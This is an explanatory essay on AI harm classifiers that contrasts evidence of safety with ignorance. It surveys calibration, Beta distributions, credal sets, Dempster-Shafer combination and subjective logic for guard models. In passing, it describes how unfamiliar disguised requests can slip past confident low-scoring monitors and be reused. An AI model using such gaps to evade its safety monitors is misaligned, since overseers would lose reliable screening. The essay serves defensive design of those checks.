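# Representing ignorance separately from evidence of safety in AI harm classifiers

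## What a safety score says, and what it leaves out

A harm classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is dangerous. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. Most classifiers produce one number, a probability of harm, and the request goes through when the number is low. The number can be low because the request resembles thousands of earlier ones that turned out harmless, but it can also be low when the request resembles nothing in the classifier's training data, in which case the number is little more than a default. Statisticians, logicians and engineers have methods for recording this ignorance as a separate quantity. Whether harm classifiers should include them depends partly on where the single number comes from.

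### From text to verdict

The usual harm classifier for a chatbot is a guard model, which is often a language model and labels a prompt, a response or a proposed action as safe or unsafe. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) traces the design to Llama Guard (2023) and gives the size of current guards as 1 to 9 billion parameters.

Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, reproduce the form that Llama Guard receives. It opens with an instruction to check for unsafe content, lists the forbidden categories, gives the conversation, and requires that the first line of the answer read "safe" or "unsafe". A language model writes by computing a raw score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then picking one. To get a probability, the operator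 keeps the raw scores $z$ of just two tokens and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Only the difference between the two raw scores affects the result, so scores of 2 and 2 give 0.5, as do scores of 12 and 12. Nobody trains the raw scores to measure amounts of evidence, so their overall size may carry little information, but this step discards any information it does carry.

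A threshold then turns the probability into an action. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a small classifier for prompts, blocks a prompt if its harm probability reaches the threshold and otherwise allows it. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lets each customer adjust the threshold and suggests settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, with lower thresholds blocking more. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless requests trigger a false alarm. For one monitor, a gpt-oss model, the scores clustered so close to 1 that the threshold fell within a hundred-millionth of 1, and numerical noise decided some verdicts. Guards that score a response while the chatbot is still writing it need a slightly longer rule. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a probability at every token and flags the response after one very high score or two fairly high ones in a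 row, so its output is still a yes or a no.

### Calibration

A probability is useful to an operator only if it matches what happens. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that turn out correct: of all the verdicts a guard gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be right. Confidence here belongs to the verdict and not to the harm, so a harm score of 0.01 amounts to a "safe" verdict with confidence 0.99. The common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

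$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{Acc}(B_m) - \text{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a guard model gives 800 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 200 at 65% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 9%. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models and found them poorly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident.

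Better calibration would be useful, but it would not show whether a low harm score comes from evidence of safety or from ignorance. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all the inputs in a bin, and the same bin can contain inputs of both kinds.

### Two requests with the same score

Suppose a classifier has seen 1,000 requests of the same kind as request A, and 10 of them were harmful. It has never seen a request of the same kind as request B, so it gives B the base rate of harm among all requests, which is 1%. Both requests score 0.01, so any threshold on the score will either block both or let both through.

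The scores may even be perfectly calibrated. If one in a hundred unfamiliar kinds of request is entirely harmful, such as a new way of disguising dangerous questions, and the other ninety-nine are harmless, then requests like B are harmful 1% of the time on average. But while a thousand more requests of A's kind will include about ten harmful ones, a thousand more of B's kind will be either all harmless or all harmful. Someone who has found a harmful kind can keep using it. Closely examining one request of B's kind would also be worthwhile, because it would show whether the rest are harmful, while examining one of A's kind would reveal almost nothing.

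The same difference affects how far one new case should move the estimate, which the score of 0.01 doesn't show. If the next request of A's kind proves harmful, the rate goes from 10 in 1,000 to 11 in 1,001, or about 1.1%. For B, the change depends on how much weight the classifier gives the base rate. A single harmful example raises the estimate from 1% to about 50% if the base rate counts as much as one past case, but only to 2% if it counts as much as a hundred.

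Real guard models don't have a table of request types, and an unfamiliar request won't necessarily score near the base rate. It might score 0.0001 or 0.99. The pair is a simplification, and arguably a generous one, because it assumes that the classifier falls back on a sensible default.

### Four states of evidence

A and B are two of four possible situations. The evidence about a request can point mostly to harm or mostly to safety. There can be plenty of it on both sides, which is conflict: a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller resembles what nurses ask and also what people in danger ask. And there can be little or none on either side, which is ignorance. In terms of similar past requests:

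| State | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly evidence of harm | 990 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Mostly evidence of safety (request A) | 10 | 990 | 0.01 |
| Conflict | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Ignorance (request B) | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The score in the last cell is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero. The designer or the training process therefore has to supply a value, but any value between 0 and 1 could also come from real evidence. A default of 0.01 makes ignorance look like safety, while a default of 0.5 makes it look like conflicting evidence. Choosing a different default doesn't solve this, because a single score can't represent the table's two independent quantities.

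A single-score representation gives the probability of harm as one number, which is compared with a threshold. A two-channel representation instead records evidence of harm and evidence of safety as separate amounts, and leaves whatever neither supports as ignorance.

In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), the philosopher of science John Norton argues that ordinary probability does not distinguish evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence that supports its opposite. This is because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so a score of 0.01 for harm is also a score of 0.99 for safety. The 0.99 for request A is based on 990 harmless cases, while the 0.99 for request B is not based on anything about the request.

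Asking two questions instead of one is easy. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) asks a language model separately whether it can verify a factual statement and whether it can refute it. Answering no to both counts as a gap in the model's knowledge. In the paper's own example, though, the model could neither verify nor refute a statement about who discovered America, on the grounds that perspectives differ. That sounds more like conflict than ignorance, which suggests that the answers need careful interpretation.

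### Balance and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes described the quantity that a safety score leaves out, which is the weight of the evidence. Weight is how much evidence there is, as distinct from its balance, or which way it points. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way, Keynes wrote, there is "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". Loosely speaking, he took weight to measure the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability to measure the difference between them.

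Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, imagines two urns of 100 balls, each ball black or white. Someone has drawn two balls from the first urn, putting each one back, and one was black. The same person has made a million draws from the second urn, and half were black. The balance of evidence is the same for both urns, and the natural estimate of the chance that the next ball is black is one half. But the weight of evidence is greater for the second urn, and many people would rather bet on that one.

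Keynes thought that every probability, even one of low weight, correctly reflects its own evidence, and that a weightier one is not "more likely to be right". On his view, a score of 0.01 for request B could be correct and still be a poor basis for a decision. He was also unsure whether weight had much practical significance, and later critics of the idea have shared that doubt.

Keynes also assumed that relevant evidence always adds weight, which looks too simple. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, describes an urn of 100 lottery tickets, 10 of them blue, from which someone is about to draw one. The chance of blue is 0.1. We then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where the share of blue is somewhere between 0.2 and 1. We now have more information but a much vaguer estimate. Peden concludes, as the philosopher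 Brian Weatherson had, that weight can fall when relevant evidence is added, and reads the philosopher James Joyce as implicitly agreeing.

Request A's 1,000 precedents are evidence about it only if it belongs in the same group as them. If A also contains a passage in a notation that none of them had, the relevant group may be requests with that notation. That group would be much smaller, perhaps empty, and A would then be a case like B. How much evidence a classifier has about a request therefore depends on how finely it sorts requests into kinds, and no level of detail is obviously correct.

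### When finding nothing is evidence

Medical statisticians know a version of the confusion between A and B. People often call a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments, as though it had shown them to be equal. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800, so it had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that the investigators considered worthwhile. It found no significant difference, and the investigators declared the treatments equally effective, but their results were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Altman and Bland advise readers who see the phrase "there is no evidence that" to ask first whether there is any information at all.

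The slogan in their title is not strictly true, however. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to a dispute among geologists in the 1890s and to Dugald Bell, who later went against it himself. Bell argued that the sea had never covered a certain stretch of land, because it would have left traces in countless places and hardly any had been found. His reasoning was sound, because finding nothing is strong evidence of absence when a search would probably have found the thing, but very weak evidence otherwise.

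How much a finding of no danger should lower the estimated risk depends on how well the tests detect danger. Suppose 10% of new kinds of request are dangerous, and testers examine one kind and find no danger. If their tests catch 95% of dangerous kinds and never raise a false alarm, the chance that this one is dangerous drops from 10% to about 0.6%. If the tests catch only 5%, it drops to 9.5%. The number of requests tested also matters. If three requests are tested and all are harmless, the harm rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. With three hundred harmless requests, that upper limit falls to 1%.

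So "no sign of harm" is a reasonable basis for allowing request A, because a thousand requests like it have been examined. It isn't one for request B, because nobody has examined requests like that. Brewer defends treating a failure to find something as evidence of its absence, even when the search was unlikely to succeed, because this gives scientists something definite to test. That seems a good policy for geologists, who have time to revise their conclusions, but it is little help to a guard model that must decide on one request in a fraction of a second.

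### Not knowing, refusing, and hard cases

If a classifier could recognise that it had too little basis to judge request B, one option would be to abstain, giving no verdict. Abstention differs from a safety refusal, in which a system declines a request because fulfilling it would be harmful. The two may look the same to the user, but a refusal is meant to be final, while an abstention leads to review by a human or a larger model, or to a follow-up question.

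*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language chatbots, has separate actions for ignorance and evidence of safety. It refuses a prompt when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if its uncertainty score is at least 0.45, and allows it if not. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest label, so if a familiar prompt and an unfamiliar one both get 0.01 for "unsafe" and 0.99 for "safe", both have an uncertainty of 0.01 and are allowed. With only two labels, these thresholds could never send anything to review, because an "unsafe" probability below 0.43 leaves more than 0.57 for "safe" and therefore an uncertainty below 0.43. The review action catches prompts whose probability is spread over several labels, but it can't catch an unfamiliar prompt that the classifier scores confidently.

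A third label can also mean something other than ignorance. The guard model Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. A controversial text may be clear and familiar, yet sensible people may disagree over whether a chatbot should produce it. Resolving that disagreement requires a policy decision rather than more data. Wang and Li point out that public test sets apply inconsistent standards to such material, and they object to the label because it sends more work to human reviewers. They prefer one score with an adjustable threshold. That is reasonable for borderline cases, since a stricter customer can set a stricter threshold, but it doesn't help with request B, which is difficult for reasons unrelated to anyone's standards.

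Abstention has a drawback too, since a guard that abstained on everything new would overwhelm its reviewers. Keynes observed that getting more information before acting is often wise but at some point stops being worth the trouble, and he could find no principle for deciding where that point is.

### Two separate questions

People can accept that a classifier should report more than one number without adopting imprecise probability, the family of methods that describe belief by a set or range of probabilities instead of one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports its findings with two terms. Hill quotes its judgement, given with "medium confidence", that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "medium confidence" describes the quality and amount of the evidence.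 To describe its evidence, a guard model could report a count of similar past requests or a measure of distance from the training data.

Even people who want an extra number disagree on the second question, whether it should come from imprecise probability. Peden defends a measure due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which weight is 1 minus the width of the probability range. Request A, with a range of roughly 0.005 to 0.018, would have a weight of about 0.99, and request B, with a range from 0 to 1, would have a weight of zero. Hill objects that a single set of probabilities cannot easily express the thought "one half for both urns, but with less confidence in the first", and proposes a nested series of sets, one for each level of confidence. Norton rejects sets of probabilities altogether, as an attempt to use the wrong tools to imitate a logic in which support does not add up to 1.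 Belief functions and subjective logic, two other formal systems, give ignorance its own share of the total. A plain count of precedents would be enough to separate A from B if a guard model could reliably identify similar past requests.

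## Formal ways to record ignorance

Request A resembles 10 harmful and 990 harmless past requests, while request B resembles none. Four well-developed methods can turn such counts into a statement about whether a request is harmful (H) or safe (S): a probability distribution over the harm rate, a set of probabilities, a mass function, and an opinion in subjective logic. All four distinguish A from B, but they differ in how much they commit the classifier to claiming about B and in how they handle disagreement between two detectors.

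### A distribution over the harm rate

The most conservative method stays within ordinary probability. Instead of one number for the chance of harm, the classifier holds a probability distribution over every possible harm rate $p$ among requests of the same kind. This is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over a probability. Statisticians usually choose a Beta distribution, which has two parameters:

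$$f(p) \propto p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and it clusters more tightly around the mean as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. Learning is a matter of counting, because each harmful precedent adds 1 to $\alpha$ and each harmless one adds 1 to $\beta$. The starting values come from a base rate $a$ and a prior weight $W$, which is the number of past cases that the base rate counts for. After $r$ harmful and $s$ harmless cases,

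$$\alpha = r + aW, \qquad \beta = s + (1-a)W$$

With a base rate of 0.01 and a prior weight of 2, request A gets Beta(10.02, 991.98) and request B gets Beta(0.02, 1.98). Both have a mean of 0.01, but the standard deviation is about 0.003 for A and 0.057 for B. The chance that more than a tenth of similar requests are harmful is practically zero for A and about 3% for B. One harmful case would raise the mean for B to 0.34 but barely change the mean for A.

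The prior weight also represents how similar requests of one kind are to each other. If unfamiliar kinds are nearly always either entirely harmless or entirely harmful, $W$ should be close to 0. At $W = 0.01$, B's distribution has about 99% of its probability very near 0 and about 1% very near 1, and a single harmful example raises the estimate to 99%. For guard models with several categories of harm, the Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose, with one parameter per category.

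So someone who insists on exact probabilities can still record ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a related way that defenders of exact probabilities can reply, which is that a well-supported probability is more resilient, so new evidence moves it less. But B's distribution is still a definite opinion. With a prior weight of 2, it gives a 97% probability that at most a tenth of requests like B are harmful, although the classifier has had no examples of such requests.

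### Sets of probabilities

Anyone who finds that excessive can use a set of probabilities, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities and together cover all the opinions that the evidence allows. The lower probability of harm is the lowest that any member gives, and the upper probability is the highest.

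The statistician Peter Walley, a leading developer of this approach, proposed a version for counts called the imprecise Dirichlet model. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, explain that it keeps the prior weight but lets the base rate run from 0 to 1:

$$\underline{P}(H) = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad \overline{P}(H) = \frac{r+W}{r+s+W}$$

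With a prior weight of 2, the range is 0.010 to 0.012 for A and 0 to 1 for B. A's range is narrower than the 0.005 to 0.018 used earlier for Kyburg's measure because it reflects only doubt about the base rate, not chance variation in which thousand cases turned up. As Gao and colleagues warn, the true probability can lie outside this range.

One awkward property of sets of probabilities is that evidence can't narrow a set that includes every possible prior, which the encyclopedia calls belief inertia. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 95% of harmful kinds of request and 5% of harmless ones, and it raises one for B. A 50% prior probability of harm rises to 95%, but a 0.1% prior rises only to about 2%. Because the set includes priors arbitrarily close to 0, the range after the alarm is still 0 to 1, and further alarms don't narrow it. Walley accepted this as the consequence of starting from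 complete ignorance, and noted that priors slightly short of it can give reasonable results. His model for counts avoids the problem because no prior in the set weighs more than $W$ cases. One harmful example narrows B's range to between 0.33 and 1.

The width of the range is an unreliable measure of ignorance when evidence conflicts. If two thoroughly tested guard models put the probability of harm at 0.1 and 0.9, a committee that includes both opinions has a range of 0.1 to 0.9. That is nearly as wide as B's range, even though there is plenty of evidence.

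A range can even widen when someone learns something. In a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White, a friend picks a claim you know nothing about. The friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with the claim showing. Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 0.5. Now the coin has landed heads only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads is anywhere from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had come up. The encyclopedia concludes from this effect, called dilation, that a narrow range doesn't always reflect a lot of evidence.

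### Mass functions

Dempster-Shafer theory began with the work of the statistician Arthur Dempster in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. The theory distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes. With two outcomes, H and S, a mass function $m$ consists of three numbers that add up to 1: the mass on H, the mass on S, and the mass on the set {H, S}. The mass on {H, S} is uncommitted, because it represents evidence that favours neither outcome.

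Cuzzolin (2018), in *Visions of a Generalized Probability Theory*, gives the two standard summaries. The belief in a claim $A$ is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely within it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it:

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B), \qquad \text{Pl}(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \emptyset} m(B) = 1 - \text{Bel}(\text{not } A)$$

Belief in harm is thus $m(H)$, and the plausibility of harm is $m(H)$ plus the uncommitted mass. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, illustrate belief and plausibility with a table of cases, some only partly known. Suppose reviewers mark 20 of 100 similar requests as harmful and 50 as safe, and leave 30 undecided. At least 20 and at most 50 of the requests are harmful, so belief in harm is 0.2 and its plausibility is 0.5.

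Without any evidence, all the mass is on {H, S}, so belief in harm is 0 and its plausibility is 1. Cuzzolin argues that this is better than giving every outcome an equal probability, because equal probabilities depend on how someone divides the outcomes. "Harmful" and "safe" would each get a half. If a designer splits "harmful" into "weapons" and "self-harm", each of the three outcomes gets a third, and the probability of harm rises to two thirds without any new evidence. The uncommitted mass stays at 1 under both divisions. A base rate from real data would also avoid the problem, if such a rate exists for unfamiliar requests.

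When H and S are the only options, a mass function holds the same information as a range of probabilities for H. The range starts at $m(H)$, and its width is the uncommitted mass.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic puts a base rate back in. An opinion about harm has four parts: belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and base rate $a$, where the first three add up to 1. Gao and colleagues give the formulas that derive an opinion from counts. With a prior weight of 2, they are

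$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

The opinion also yields a single probability, the projected probability, which shares out the uncertainty according to the base rate:

$$P = b + a\,u$$

At a base rate of 0.01, the four states of evidence look like this:

| State | $r$ | $s$ | $b$ | $d$ | $u$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly evidence of harm | 990 | 10 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.988 |
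| Mostly evidence of safety (request A) | 10 | 990 | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Conflict | 500 | 500 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.499 |
| Ignorance (request B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.010 |

A and B have the same projected probability, but their uncertainties are 0.002 and 1. An operator could keep the existing threshold on $P$ and add a second one on $u$.

Uncertainty depends only on the total number of cases, so conflict between them doesn't affect it. Researchers call this quantity vacuity and measure conflict separately, as dissonance. With two outcomes, dissonance is twice the smaller of $b$ and $d$, which is 0.02 for A, 0 for B and 0.998 for the state of conflict.

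The scale of $u$ is partly a convention because it depends on the prior weight, $W$. Reducing $u$ to 0.1 takes 18 cases when $W$ is 2, but 180 when $W$ is 20. Gao and colleagues report that neural networks built on these formulas usually set $W$ to the number of categories, and that a later variant makes it adjustable because subjective logic does not require that choice. A threshold such as "send to review if $u$ exceeds 0.2" therefore means little unless $W$ is specified.

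An opinion about two outcomes is a Beta distribution in different notation, and each can be converted into the other without loss if the base rate and the prior weight are known. The opinion has the advantage of showing the amount of ignorance directly, while a reader of the Beta distribution has to calculate it from $\alpha + \beta$.

### Combining two detectors

Many safety systems run several detectors on the same request. Suppose detector 1 finds signs of harm and assigns 0.6 to H, leaving 0.4 uncommitted. Detector 2 finds signs of safety and assigns 0.5 to S, leaving 0.5 uncommitted. Dempster's rule merges the two mass functions into one.

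Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, sets out the reasoning behind the rule. It is easiest to follow if 0.6 is the probability that detector 1 is working properly on this request. If it is working, the request is harmful, and if it isn't, its report means nothing. Likewise, detector 2 has a 0.5 probability of working, and if it is, the request is safe. If the detectors fail independently, the probability of each combination is a product:

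| Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Both H and S, which is impossible |
| Working | Not working | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | H |
| Not working | Working | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | S |
| Not working | Not working | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Nothing |

No request is both harmful and safe, so the detectors can't both be working. The rule removes the 0.3 for that case, which is the conflict, and divides everything else by the remaining 0.7. That leaves 0.43 on H, 0.29 on S and 0.29 uncommitted. Belief in harm is 0.43 and its plausibility is 0.71. In general, with $K$ for the conflict,

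$$(m_1 \oplus m_2)(A) = \frac{1}{1-K} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

for every non-empty set $A$. The order in which the detectors report makes no difference.

Wilson finds a gap in Dempster's own account of the rule. Dempster first assumes that the sources are independent and then uses the fact that certain combinations are impossible, but anyone who knew that fact at the outset shouldn't have assumed independence. Shafer later described a situation in which both steps make sense. Several people each choose a secret code at random and use it to send a true message. Someone who receives the messages discovers only after trying every code that some combinations of codes would make the messages contradict each other. Wilson instead justifies the rule by showing that only Dempster's rule satisfies two obvious constraints and two "arguably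 reasonable" assumptions.

The combined result's uncommitted mass, 0.29, is smaller than either detector's, even though the detectors contradict each other. Ignorance falls because there is more evidence, but the result doesn't show the conflict unless someone reports $K$ separately.

Subjective logic can combine detectors by adding their counts, which in this example gives the same result as Dempster's rule. With a prior weight of 2, an uncertainty of 0.4 corresponds to three cases and an uncertainty of 0.5 to two. Adding three harmful and two harmless cases gives a belief of 3/7 (0.43), and a disbelief and an uncertainty of 2/7 (0.29) each. But the two methods give different results when detectors agree. If both detectors give 0.6 to H, Dempster's rule gives 0.84, because the chance that both have failed is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the counts gives six harmful cases and a belief of 0.75.

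### Zadeh's counterexample

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized Dempster's rule with an example about two doctors. One gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They agree only on the tumour, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 is conflict, which the rule removes by dividing the tumour's 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001. The result is 1, meaning the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

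Guard models could run into the same problem. Suppose one gives 0.99 to "weapons" and 0.01 to "harmless", while another gives 0.99 to "self-harm" and 0.01 to "harmless". Both give 0.99 to a harmful category, yet combining their outputs with Dempster's rule gives 1 to "harmless". If the operator merges the two harmful categories before combining the outputs, the rule instead gives 0.9999 to "harmful".

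*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory of combination, shows that the rule still gives a tumour, the diagnosis the two doctors share, a value of 1 however small their probabilities for it are, as long as neither is zero. If either is zero, the rule gives no result.

The result is less absurd than it looks, because the first doctor gave concussion a probability of exactly zero and the second gave zero to meningitis. If both were entirely trustworthy, a tumour would be the only diagnosis left. Ordinary probability gives the same answer when someone multiplies the two sets of numbers and rescales them. Neither doctor admits any ignorance, so the example is really about placing complete trust in a probability of zero, which nobody should do.

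### Replies to Zadeh

Discounting builds this distrust into the inputs. Shafer's formula, as *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) presents it, multiplies every mass by a reliability $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and moves the remaining $1-\beta$ to the uncommitted part:

$${}^{\beta}m = \beta\,m + (1-\beta)\,m_?$$

where $m_?$ is the mass function for complete ignorance. A little of this goes a long way. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) discounts two conflicting experts by only 1% and 2%. With Zadeh's doctors, that changes the result to 0.66 for meningitis, 0.32 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. The two guard models would likewise give 0.66 to "weapons", 0.32 to "self-harm" and 0.01 to "harmless".

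Researchers disagree about where the percentages should come from. *DSmT* criticizes Rolf Haenni, a defender of Dempster's rule, for discounting the doctors by 20% without explaining why he chose 20 rather than 15 or 22. It adds that sources can conflict without being unreliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounting when there is prior information about reliability, but not as a way to fix a bad result after applying the rule. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* describes a deeper difficulty. In Shafer's theory, one is supposed to judge a source's reliability as if one hadn't seen its evidence, but a sharp disagreement between two experts is a good reason to think that one had overrated them.

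Reliability is easier to establish for guard models than for doctors, because an operator can measure it in advance on labelled requests. But the measurement only covers requests like the labelled ones. A guard model that is right 98% of the time on familiar material may need a much heavier discount on request B, and the operator would already have to know that B is unfamiliar to apply it.

Philippe Smets, another developer of belief functions, proposed leaving out the division, so that the conflict stays in the result as mass on the empty set. For the two detectors, that means 0.3 on H, 0.2 on S, 0.2 uncommitted and 0.3 in conflict. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Smets assumed an open world, in which the truth may not be on the list. Wilson sees no need for that assumption, because one can always add "none of the above" to the list,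 and calls it "perverse" to pretend that a complete list is incomplete. Even with a complete list, though, the conflict mass would usefully warn an operator that the detectors disagree.

However, *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* points out that the mass on the empty set approaches 1 as the number of combinations grows, so a high value may no longer indicate a real problem. If twenty detectors each assigned 0.9 to H and 0.1 to S, the conflict would be 0.88 even though their reports were identical.

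Other rules assign the conflict differently. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them on a milder version of Zadeh's example, with 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.99 and 0.01. Dempster's rule again gives the shared diagnosis 1. Yager's rule gives it 0.01 and treats the other 0.99 as ignorance. Dubois and Prade's rule also gives it 0.01, but puts 0.81 on "one or the other of the two main diagnoses", which seems the most sensible summary of what the doctors said. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, reworks the original numbers along lines suggested by Haenni and reaches a similar conclusion, with a plausibility of 0.99 for both meningitis and concussion and about 0.02 for the tumour. Assuming only that at least one doctor is right gives the same figures.

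With only two outcomes, "one or the other" is the same as "don't know", so Dubois and Prade's rule gives the same answer as Yager's. For the two detectors, the options are:

| Rule | H | S | Uncommitted | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | Removed |
| Smets | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Yager | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Counted as uncommitted |

Yager's rule is the cautious choice if ignorance and conflict both lead to human review. It is a poor choice if they need different responses, such as collecting more examples of an unfamiliar kind of request or settling a policy disagreement. For a harm classifier, Smets's version seems the most informative of the three, at least with few detectors.

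### Why the sources must be independent

Dempster's rule multiplies the masses, which is correct only if the detectors fail independently. Wilson notes that it can be hard to know when this holds, or even what "independent" means for evidence. Daniel, a belief-function researcher, lists dependence as one of the often misunderstood aspects of combining beliefs.

How much it matters is clear from the two detectors. Detector 1 works with probability 0.6 and detector 2 with probability 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the limits for two events whose relationship is unknown, and here they put the probability that both are working between 0.1 and 0.5. Independence is just one possibility in between, 0.3. Taking each value in turn and removing the impossible case as before gives:

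| Probability that both work | H | S | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (as little overlap as possible) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.3 (independent) | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 (as much overlap as possible) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

Combining the same two reports can leave no ignorance or leave 0.8 of the mass uncommitted, depending on the relationship between their sources, which is not given in either report. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* develops a general rule that accepts any such relationship and includes Dempster's rule as a special case, but someone must still specify the relationship.

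Zadeh and Ralescu would not combine these detectors. They treat two sources as two columns of labels for the same cases, and combine them only if the table can be filled in without a contradiction in any row. If one column marks 60% of cases as harmful and the other marks 50% as safe, at least 10% of the rows must contain a contradiction. This test is arguably too strict for detectors known to be fallible.

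Two guard models trained on overlapping data are not independent. In the interpretation behind Dempster's rule, a guard model is "not working" on a request when its training included nothing relevant to that request. Two guard models trained on the same public datasets will tend to have missed the same kinds of request and learned the same labelling mistakes. The dependence is stronger if one of them was trained to imitate the other's verdicts, or if both started from the same language model.

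Suppose two guard models each have no relevant evidence for 10% of requests. If their gaps are independent, both are ignorant about 1% of requests, but if the gaps coincide, both are ignorant about 10%. Dempster's rule would give an ignorance of 0.01 even when the gaps coincide and 0.1 is correct. The error would fall on requests like B, which the uncommitted mass is meant to identify. The problem is worse when the models agree. Two copies of a guard model that gives 0.6 to S produce a combined belief in safety of 0.84, and ten copies produce 0.9999, although the extra copies add no evidence. Adding counts in subjective logic has the same weakness because it counts the same training examples twice, but developers who have kept track of the examples could count each one once.

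*Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects Dempster's rule even for separate sources. Suppose two sources examine a coin and both report that it lands heads 70% of the time. The rule combines the reports into 84%, a stronger bias than either source found. According to the paper, the rule applies to one phenomenon a calculation suited to two unrelated ones. Whether the objection applies to guard models depends on what their numbers mean. If 0.7 is the share of similar requests that proved harmful, two guard models that both output 0.7 should leave the estimate at 0.7. If it is the probability that a detector has correctly recognised something harmful, a second detector that works separately adds support. A guard model trained to output calibrated probabilities is closer to the first case.

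### What each method can express

A second-order distribution can describe the shape of the uncertainty. For example, it can distinguish the belief that B is almost certainly all harmless, but possibly all harmful, from the belief that B is some unknown mixture, while a range from 0 to 1 fits both. The difference affects how much a single example should change the estimate for B.

Sets of probabilities can represent non-numerical judgements. An analyst may think a strange request is at least as likely to concern malware as weapons, and have no further opinion. A set can contain exactly the probability distributions that satisfy this condition. A mass function can't represent that set, and a single Dirichlet distribution would have to add details that the analyst doesn't believe. Sets are also the natural way to represent unknown dependence between two detectors, because they can keep the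 whole range of results for belief in harm, from 0.20 to 0.56.

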